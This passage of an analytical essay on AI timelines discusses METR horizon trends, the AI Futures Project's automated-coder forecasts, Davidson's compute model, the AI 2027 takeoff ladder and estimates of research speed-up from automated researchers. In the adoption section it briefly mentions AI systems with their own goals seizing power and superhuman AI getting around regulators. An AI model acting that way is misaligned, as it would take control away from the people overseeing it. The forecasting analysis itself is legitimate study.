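Nobody has derived the required horizon from anything, and even careful forecasters change it readily. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the group's scenario *AI 2027*, cut the 80% horizon he required for fully automated coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

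There are arguments for setting the required horizon even lower. METR counts something as a long task only if nobody can split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Much of a researcher's year consists of jobs that take days or weeks, and if a manager (human or AI) can divide the work well, the workers don't need a year-long horizon. But dividing the work, and noticing after four months that the whole project was a mistake, may be the very skills that long tasks are meant to test. The AI Futures Project now says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

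### The dispute over a speeding-up trend

All the dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. *AI 2027* also used a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A small acceleration makes a large difference to the date. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon at 50% success reaches a work-year at the end of 2027. The doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on) add up to 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029. On this curve a work-year and a work-century are only ten months apart, so most of the disagreement about the required horizon has little effect on the forecast date.

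There is a reasonable case for expecting some acceleration. An AI that could match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so anyone who thinks such an AI is possible has to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point. This argument doesn't establish when, and a forecaster who puts the bend in the next two years is assuming an early onset without evidence. METR tested a curve of this general kind, a hyperbola, on models released up to March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better.

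*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's August 2025 result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter could not see how any model would reach the four hours that the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* predicted for the end of that year. None did, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes that December. Mythos Preview then reached three to four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve. Critics of the curve were right about 2025, but this jump made it look more plausible than it had at the end of that year.

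FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, had already dissented. It thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the forecast, has since said that he distrusted the model at the time. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown problems. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

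The group replied most fully in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They concede that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including that different views about acceleration lead to vastly different dates. They still expect the trend to be exponential for some time, then become superexponential as full automation of coding approaches. They have also moved most of their weight to a method that depends less on assumptions about acceleration.

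### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when the automated coder will arrive. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone covers writing software but not choosing what to investigate, so it falls short of the automated researcher that the strict tests for onset require.

The group's model first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to that growth, until effective compute reaches that level. The horizon is one way to make the first estimate. In August, the group added two more: the revenue of the leading AI developer and how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, which the group calls coding uplift.

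Coding uplift gets the most weight. Without AI the uplift is 1, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this contribution doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. AI's contribution then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028.

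The forecast's weak point is its estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that he believes understated the gain. Starting from 1.04 and keeping his other estimates unchanged gives a date of spring 2030. His doubling time is also shaky because it draws on Anthropic staff surveys that are hard to compare. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is an average over a different group. Taken literally, the surveys imply a doubling every two months. The group's correction for Mythos Preview's unusual strength raises this to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo raised it again to five months in deference to colleagues.

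A reader of AI Futures Project raised a deeper objection, that evidence of AI speeding up engineers doesn't show that it can work without them. However much AI multiplies engineers' output, the result is still zero if there are no engineers. The full model partly answers this by estimating the share of coding tasks AI can do and assuming that it eventually reaches 100%. But that assumes the point in dispute, and evidence of AI coders working alone would be more useful than another survey of human coders.

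The revenue method is cruder. Revenue at the leading developer has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the authors guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing a company allocates to customers.

All three methods give nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo finds striking. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that supported their existing views.

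### The medians and what moved them

The group's forecasts have moved later, then earlier. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had automated coding arriving in early 2027. Lifland said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, they moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, respectively.

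The April change came partly from new data. The group switched to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger task suite on which METR had re-estimated 14 models, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both men shortened their doubling times from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's new doubling time and lower requirement, applied to Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, bring the date forward by almost two years. The shorter doubling time accounts for about sixteen months of that.

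The forecast timelines shortened slightly again in August. Brendan Halstead, who joined the other two as a forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model had given him 70% and nearly 90%, which he lowered to account for overconfidence.

The authors also scored *AI 2027* against events and found that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The scoring is a useful check on the past, but these dates assume that the rest of the scenario will be equally accurate. All the August forecasts also assume that AI companies move as fast as is technically feasible. Regulation or a voluntary pause would make the dates later.

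Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have not converged as the dates approach, and in April they still differed by two years. When a commenter pointed out the same lack of convergence in their forecasts for a later milestone, Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning". Because the two differ this much despite sharing a model and most of their evidence, an outsider has little reason to give a more precise forecast.

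### Dates from inside the companies

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, just before Kokotajlo's median forecast of April. According to The Gentle Light, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has said that OpenAI may miss this target. Anthropic gives no date for full automation, but thinks that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the horizon trend holds.

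The earliest date comes from an outside blogger, thezvi, who wrote after METR's November report on Anthropic that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the work. Even without a major obstacle, full automation could take more than a year, since much work may remain.

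Outside the forecasting groups, opinion depends a good deal on where people work. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of AI research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw the path as clear. Academics more often expected obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

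Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased models. They also work where belief in rapid progress attracts recruits and investors, while academics told the interviewers that their own culture rewards scepticism. The sample can't show who is right, because the interviewers invited 182 people, found many of the participants through personal contacts, and finished before the models of 2026 existed.

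### The case for a later onset

Sceptics can accept every data point on METR's chart and still expect a late onset. Developers can train a model on anything they can score automatically, so the skills that benchmarks measure improve fastest. The skills that still lag are, almost by definition, hard to score. A forecaster who assumes these skills will improve as fast as the benchmarked ones will therefore predict too early a date.

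Research judgement is the most important of those gaps. Fifteen of the interviewed researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad. A doctoral student argued that more data may not help because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine learning tends to reproduce what is typical. Anthropic accepts that more computing and data might not produce a great researcher's judgement, but it thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet.

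The evidence on judgement is mixed. METR's staff rejected every AI-designed evaluation, as noted above. Halstead cites preliminary results from the company P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at research taste. P-Zero has not published them, and they cover tasks with verifiable answers, where one would expect AI to do best. The doctoral student was less pessimistic than the argument suggests, and expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within a year or two.

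Learning on the job is another gap. An employee who has spent a year on a project knows which tools break and which results not to trust. A model whose training has ended keeps only what someone writes down for it, so in many respects it starts each task like METR's freelance contractor. Better notes and longer memories may be enough to close the gap. If they aren't, a model could have a very long horizon on self-contained tasks and still do poorly at work that depends on experience with a project.

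Large projects also tend to run late. When Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, about the bottlenecks for coding agents in October 2025, he answered, "Actually making it work." Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* makes the same point about *AI 2027*, arguing that AI is far better at some tasks than at others that look no harder, and that surprises slow a complicated plan more often than they speed it up. Lifland replies to the point about unevenness that large coding projects also require fuzzy judgement, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, and that models which learn it there will be able to use it elsewhere.

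Whether that transfer happens matters more for full automation than for the automated coder. Companies can score code, so even someone persuaded by the sceptics could keep the automated coder at 2028 to 2030, but they should put full automation of research later, perhaps by several years. Nobody can yet calculate that delay by extrapolating from past data, as one can for coding, because no record of research judgement is long enough.

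## Distance: how far transformative AI is from the starting point

TAI is further from the automated coder than from the automated researcher, because the coder may still have to learn which experiments are worth running. The forecasts above put the automated coder between about 2028 and 2030. A forecaster who starts from that date but uses the distance from the automated researcher to TAI leaves out the progress needed to get from coder to researcher, and so predicts TAI too early.

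Qureshi's definition also doesn't specify a single end point. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress ends with AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, while the forecast behind *AI 2027* continues to AI that is far better than the best humans at all of them. Both meet her definition of TAI, so a forecast of TAI in her broad sense can stop at Davidson's end point.

### Effective compute

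Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured the distance by comparing the effective compute needed to train AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks with the amount needed for AI that could do 20% of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2022. His best guess was that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, or about thirteen doublings. He then simulated how effective compute would grow as spending rose and AI took over more of the research on chips and algorithms.

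He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the crossing, and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Growing by a factor of 10,000 takes almost six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate. His median estimate for the crossing was three years.

The result depends on how much total computing full automation requires. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms, and he also gave probabilities for a requirement of about 10³¹. All his probabilities assume that AI reaches full automation by 2100.

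| What the crossing covers | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks, requirement 10³⁶ | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks, requirement 10³¹ | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% to 100% of AI research tasks, requirement 10³⁶ | 10% | 30% | 70% |

If full automation takes less training compute, AI will go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing 100% in less time. AI in 2023 was well short of 20%, so a lower requirement leaves less room for a wide compute gap between 20% and 100%. Developers would also reach 20% while they could still raise training compute quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, they may have little room left to increase that share by the time AI reaches 20%.

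The last row of the table shows how much the choice of starting point matters. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI could do 20% of AI research well before it could do 20% of all tasks. Measuring from that earlier point lowers the chance of finishing within three years by 20 percentage points, as much as cutting the training requirement by a factor of 100,000 raises it.

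Using Davidson's three years in the formula from the first section risks two kinds of double counting. The three years start when AI can do 20% of tasks, and full automation of AI research comes late in that period, so adding three years to the date of full automation would count most of the gap twice. The three years also already include the help that AI gives to research, which shortened the crossing by a factor of about 2.5 in his simulations. Without that help, the crossing would take roughly seven and a half years, which is the number to divide by a speed-up.

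The factor of 10,000 is a compromise between two very different views of intelligence. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. A model three times larger, trained on proportionately more data, needs about ten times the training compute. If no amount of training would let chimpanzees do 20% of human tasks, a tenfold increase in training compute might be enough to go from below 20% of those tasks to 100%.

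The chimpanzee comparison assumes that intelligence lies on one scale, but AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson points out that machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise pass 20% of cognitive tasks by being very good at the ones that suit it, while most of the difficult work remains. The uneven abilities of current models make this possibility more convincing than the chimpanzee comparison.

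### What the update changed

Davidson's model originally gave a date of about 2040 for full automation. Training compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

An update from early 2025 used Epoch AI's trends to raise the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about twelvefold a year. That change alone moved the projected date for full automation of the economy to late 2034. The update also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied a training requirement of 2 × 10³² operations on Davidson's curve instead of 10³⁶. With both changes, the projected date became late 2028.

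The starting point of 2.5% is a guess from a range of 1% to 10%, and the result depends heavily on it. In the update's aggressive scenario, which used 10%, the economy is fully automated in 2026. That is now almost ruled out. In its central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic's August figure of 26% fits that scenario only if supervised work counts as automated.

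The update left the gap between 20% and 100% at a factor of 10,000. Closing that gap takes ten years at 2.5-fold growth a year and less than four at twelvefold growth. So the distance in years fell by more than half with no new evidence about how much harder the remaining tasks are to automate.

### Milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the distance into steps in *Takeoff Forecast*, the companion to *AI 2027*. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help and how much AI would speed up the work.

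Their first milestone is the superhuman coder, which is more demanding than the automated coder. To reach it, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only years to the next milestone: median (80% interval) | Research speed-up |
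|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job, much faster and in many copies | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's job, much faster and in many copies | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human's | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task vastly better than the best human | Not applicable | 2,000 |

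The step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher shows how the sum works. Nineteen years of human research at 25 times the speed take 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. But the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 along the way. If it rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, the time is

(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 25 ÷ 250) ÷ ln(250 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.30 years

That is between three and four months, which matches the median of the paper's own simulation. The average speed-up over the step is about 64.

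By the same method, the last step, which would take 95 years of human research, takes about two months. The three medians add up to 118 years of human research, and the median estimate for getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about one year.

### Where the years on the ladder come from

For the first step, the forecast gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at predicting which skills will turn out to be hard. It gives a 25% chance that the coder would lack some skills but developers could train them without using more computing power, which would take human engineers about two years. The remaining 60% covers cases that would take about five years, because the training needs either much more computing power or a scientific advance.

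The nineteen years come from a formula with two guesses. The first is that it takes ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 level of effort, to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher. The second is that it takes five more to match the company's best. Total research then grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next step is by definition twice as large, so total research must grow by that factor twice more: 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 34, which is 19 more than 15. If matching the best researcher took ten years' worth instead of five, the factor would be 2 and the next step would take 60 years' worth instead of 19.

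The last step is the least certain. It was estimated at one and a half jumps of the same size, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. The speed-up estimates come from reasoned guesses and small surveys, which the next section examines.

FutureSearch's forecasters thought the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher was shorter than the authors did, at 11.5 years of human research, but expected it to take a full year. Someone who used only their distance estimate would therefore miss that they expected much slower progress than the authors did.

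In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. This was already clear from the width of their intervals. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The ladder is more useful as a list of the skills AI would have to gain than as a measurement of the distances between them.

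The group's revised model, from December 2025, starts from the automated coder and adds a milestone for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is closer to TAI than superintelligence is. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and 60% within three years. This is longer than the earlier one-year median, partly because the starting milestone is easier. The group warns that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough.

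### Years at today's pace

Distance is easiest to combine with a speed-up when it is measured in years of progress at today's pace, as in the first section's formula, because this measure doesn't require knowing how many operations TAI needs or which milestone comes next.

*AI 2027* measures the distances on its ladder in years of work by a fixed number of human researchers with a fixed supply of hardware. In reality, both have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier laboratories' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown two- to threefold a year or more. With such growth, human researchers would cover the ladder's 118 years of progress in far less than 118 years. Combining the ladder's distances with speed-up estimates other than its own therefore gives wrong answers.

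Writers also mean quite different amounts by "years of progress". Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson, in later work, gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would compress three years of normal progress into one. Davidson equated those three years with a roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a decade of progress in a year or less. He counts only algorithmic progress, at a little over threefold a year, so his decade comes to a factor of 100,000. That is between four and five years on Davidson's measure, which makes the two forecasts much closer than their stated numbers of years.

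It is hard to estimate how many years away TAI is at today's pace. Subtracting the onset date from a published forecast of TAI usually gives the wrong answer, because most forecasts already allow for AI's help with research. In July 2026, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median date of 2038 for TAI, and he regards a speed-up from recursive improvement as possible. If the loop begins in 2028, the ten years from then to 2038 already include whatever speed-up he expects, so dividing them by a speed-up would count the loop's effect twice.

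A forecaster should instead estimate when TAI would arrive if AI research continued at its present pace, with AI contributing no more to that research than it does now. If the estimate is 2045 and the forecaster expects full automation in 2030, the distance is fifteen years. Opinions on that date vary widely. Even with recursive self-improvement included, Ord's 80% interval for TAI runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

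### The argument that everything else follows

Situational Awareness gives the clearest case for a short distance. Aschenbrenner argues that the loop can begin once AI can do the job of an AI researcher, which is done entirely on computers and consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, writing code and interpreting results. Sceptics often object that AI will struggle with robotics or laboratory biology, but he replies that the loop doesn't need either to begin. Once AI can do AI research, many millions of copies can work on whatever AI still does badly.

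In his sequence, automated researchers first remove the limitations that keep AI from doing other cognitive work. They then solve robotics, which he considers mainly a problem of algorithms, since the hardware is already well advanced. After that, AI speeds up the rest of science and industry. He accepts that the last 10% of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, but expects this to delay progress by a couple of years at most.

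The argument assumes that skill at AI research will turn into skill at everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same assumption. They estimate that the move from AI research to all cognitive tasks accounts for about half a jump of the one and a half in their last step, because they expect many research skills to transfer. By their formula, half a jump directly after the superintelligent AI researcher takes about 17 years of human research, or less than a month at 250 times human speed.

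### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. This argument treats the two as one. The self-improvement loop needs only narrow capabilities, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate even if AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy does not.

Suppose the loop doubles algorithmic efficiency in twelve months, then in six, then in three. If every doubling improves broad capabilities by the same amount, progress in broad capabilities accelerates too. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, broad capabilities improve at a constant rate, because the smaller gains offset the faster doublings, even as algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating.

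Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lack of data is one reason the gains could shrink. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and ordinary scaling may be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms. But other kinds of work may need data that a more efficient algorithm can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it in software, games and mathematics, with slow progress in messier fields.

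If broad capabilities don't speed up as much as algorithmic research does, we can't estimate the time to TAI by dividing a distance measured in economic work by a speed-up measured on algorithms. Suppose TAI is ten years away at the current pace, and algorithmic research goes ten times faster but broad capabilities improve only twice as fast. TAI would then take five years to arrive rather than one.

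A narrow self-improvement loop could still lead to a discovery that broadens it. The paper's example is an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating itself while in use. A system with such an algorithm could learn a new kind of work much as a person does. A developer trying to raise benchmark scores might find such an algorithm by accident, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance of that.

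Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating AI research takes such a wide range of abilities that it may come after the automation of general labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree about the range of abilities but still expect AI research to be automated early, because companies have strong reasons to automate it first and plenty of data for doing so.

If AI research requires broad abilities, it will be fully automated late, when TAI is close or has already arrived. If narrow abilities are enough, it can be fully automated early, while TAI is still far off. The strongest case for short timelines combines an early start with a short distance. This requires AI to learn research from narrow training and then apply what it learned widely, and there is little evidence so far that it can. METR's finding that models code much better than they judge research counts somewhat against this possibility.

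### Physical work, hard-to-check tasks and experience

Some obstacles add time that faster research can't remove. A robot arm takes as long to wear out whether a thousand or a million researchers are waiting for the result. If the research and the waiting cannot overlap, the crossing takes

research distance ÷ speed + waiting time

Aschenbrenner concedes that robots would take a few years longer, because testing them in the physical world is slower than in simulation and ordinary factories have to build the first ones. Suppose full automation arrives in mid-2029, TAI is ten years away at today's pace, and the loop runs at ten times that pace. TAI would then arrive in mid-2030 without any physical delay, or in mid-2033 with a three-year delay. The delay would have to exceed six and a half years to push TAI beyond 2036. So physical work makes an immediate transformation implausible but probably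 does not rule out a short timeline. The delay also matters only to the extent that TAI needs robots, and AI that did all of the world's desk work could well be transformative without them.

Tasks that are hard to check are a more serious problem, because they may slow the research as well. A model learns mathematics by attempting a problem many times and keeping what works. Ord points out that an AI learning this way to run a café at a profit might first have to run 100,000 cafés at a loss. Simulated cafés would help only if someone already knew enough about customers to simulate them accurately. Better algorithms could reduce the number of attempts. People need very few, so learning from so few is possible, but present methods are a long way from it.

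Ord separately argues that a new superintelligence would lack the experience some jobs require. He compares it to an exceptionally bright graduate, who may be the best applicant for any entry-level job but is not ready to run Apple. Senior people know a firm's culture, have earned colleagues' trust and have lived through crises. Copies can pool what they learn, so a million of them could quickly gain a million different experiences of this year, but none can experience a recession that hasn't happened yet. He puts the resulting lag at six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

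The upper end of that range would rule out a short timeline, but it applies to only a small share of jobs. Few executives have lived through more than three or four recessions, while an AI can study the records of every recession. Faster learning and good simulations would shorten the lag further. Most scientific and engineering work depends less on rare events than running a large company does. If TAI means AI that can transform science and industry, Ord's argument probably adds a year or two. It adds much more if TAI has to replace senior people in every profession.

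### When TAI exists and when society changes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly its capabilities improve, because people and organisations have to change how they work and they do so slowly. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised production around them, which took decades.

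Davidson's figures show a similar gap. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing over 95%. Besides the usual delays, he expected workers to resist being replaced and governments to be cautious about handing over decisions.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to short timelines in Qureshi's sense, which leaves adoption aside. TAI could exist in a laboratory in 2032 while most offices looked much as they do now. Someone planning for mass unemployment needs to know when TAI will be adopted, while someone worried about who will control it, or whether anyone will, needs to know when it will first exist.

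One test of whether a delay belongs to distance or adoption is whether it would remain if every firm and government wanted the system immediately. Licensing rules and cautious managers would stop mattering, so the delays they cause are part of adoption. A model that had never learned to manage people would still be unable to do it, so the time it needs to learn is part of the distance. Robots involve both kinds of delay, because working out how to control them is part of the distance and building millions of them is part of adoption.

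Adoption may also be faster than the history of electricity suggests. Factory owners had to work out how to use electric motors, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could plan its own introduction. Davidson thinks superhuman AI might find ways around many barriers, for instance by persuading regulators with good arguments. Aschenbrenner expects military competition to force governments to drop restrictions they would otherwise keep. Davidson also warns that AI systems with goals of their own could change the world very suddenly if they became able to seize power, because people would no longer control how AI was used.

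Slow adoption can still delay TAI itself by reducing the money available for research. Cunningham and colleagues note that if progress continues to depend on more computing power, even minor obstacles to releasing models will slow revenue growth and therefore growth in computing power.

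## Speed: the first speed-up from automated researchers

How soon AI covers the remaining distance depends on how much faster research goes once automated researchers take over. To estimate this speed-up, a forecaster first works out how many automated researchers a company's chips can run. The forecaster then lowers the estimate because each researcher contributes less when many work at once, and because they lack the computing power to run some experiments. The result is the speed-up at full automation, before the automated researchers have built anything better than themselves.

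### Counting the researchers

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of researchers a company's chips can stand in for is the number of tokens they can generate in a day divided by the number needed for a researcher's day of work. GovAI puts OpenAI's capacity at roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which gives 20 million researchers. GovAI allows for an error of about a factor of ten either way, so its range is 2 million to 200 million.

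GovAI took its method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which estimated that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Because the two counts share a method, they do not independently confirm each other. Forethought used a different method. In 2025 it estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number of copies would reach many millions within a few years.

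In 2024 Aschenbrenner had also written of many millions of copies. Companies are so far using many fewer. In 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents in use on one internal platform. Aschenbrenner was estimating how many copies the chips could run once AI could do the whole job, so Anthropic's figure doesn't refute him. As long as agents need supervision, a company has little reason to run more than its staff can oversee.

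The 500,000 tokens is the weakest number in GovAI's count. A model generated that many in up to eight hours, but it may need far more or far fewer to do a day of a good researcher's work. Forethought points out that the first systems able to do all of AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, and full automation would at first add little to the workforce.

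The cost disadvantage would probably not last long. GovAI cites evidence that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a thousandfold disadvantage would disappear in one to three years. Some of the fall came from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer.

The count also depends on the test for onset. Suppose AI only just passes the equal-cost test, a researcher costs $1 million a year, and the company can spend $10 billion a year on running models for research. It can then afford 10,000 copies, which is five times the present staff of a company with 2,000 researchers. GovAI's estimate of 20 million copies also assumes that OpenAI would devote all its capacity to research and stop serving customers. A tenth of that capacity would run 2 million.

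### Losses from working in parallel

A thousand researchers do not make progress a thousand times as fast as one. They duplicate each other's work, and some of them have to wait for others to finish. Economists usually describe this with an exponent:

speed-up = (increase in researchers)^λ

If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. Going from 2,000 people to 20 million copies, a ten-thousandfold increase, speeds up progress by a factor of 100. The factor is about 16 if λ is 0.3 and about 630 if it is 0.7.

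Nobody has a reliable value of λ for AI research. GovAI averages central estimates from three AI subfields and gets 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That is hard to believe, because crowding should make the rate less than double. The estimates come from a period in which computing power grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from computing power.

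Even a correct exponent may not hold for increases this large. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the standard formula allows research to go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. For example, he says, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. He argues that a field can use only so many researchers at any given time, and that raising this limit itself takes research. His example of such research is Anthropic's development of agent teams, in which many agents coordinate on one project.

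Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Replacing people with AI could therefore raise the limit a great deal in one step. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make their models more varied than human teams, though at present the models are much less varied.

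A company can avoid some of the loss by running faster copies instead of more of them. With λ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress about three times as fast. Making the same researchers think ten times as fast adds no one to coordinate, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run.

### Experiments need chips too

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and hiring more researchers does not increase it. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for the final training of released models (cited in Cunningham et al.).

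How much a shortage of experiments would hold researchers back depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. If the elasticity is zero, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like drivers and taxis, so adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

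With equal weights on the two inputs, each measured as a multiple of its present amount, the standard formula is

research output = (½ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity. The formula breaks down at exactly one, where output is the square root of compute times labour. Suppose labour rises a hundredfold, experimental compute stays fixed, and working in parallel costs nothing. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. At an elasticity of 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

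| Elasticity | Labour ×100, equal weights | Labour ×10,000, equal weights | Labour ×100, one-third weight on labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 16 |

With equal weights on labour and experiments, output at an elasticity of 0.5 can never rise above twice its starting level, so increasing labour ten-thousandfold instead of a hundredfold adds almost nothing. Any elasticity below one imposes a limit, but the limit rises steeply as the elasticity approaches one. It is 16 times the starting level at an elasticity of 0.8 and more than 500 times at 0.9. To rule out a large first speed-up, a sceptic therefore has to show that the elasticity is well below one, not just that labour and experiments are complements.

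The speed-up also depends on the weights. If companies spend efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of their spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, and the last column is based on that estimate. At an elasticity of one, this cuts the speed-up from 10 to 5.

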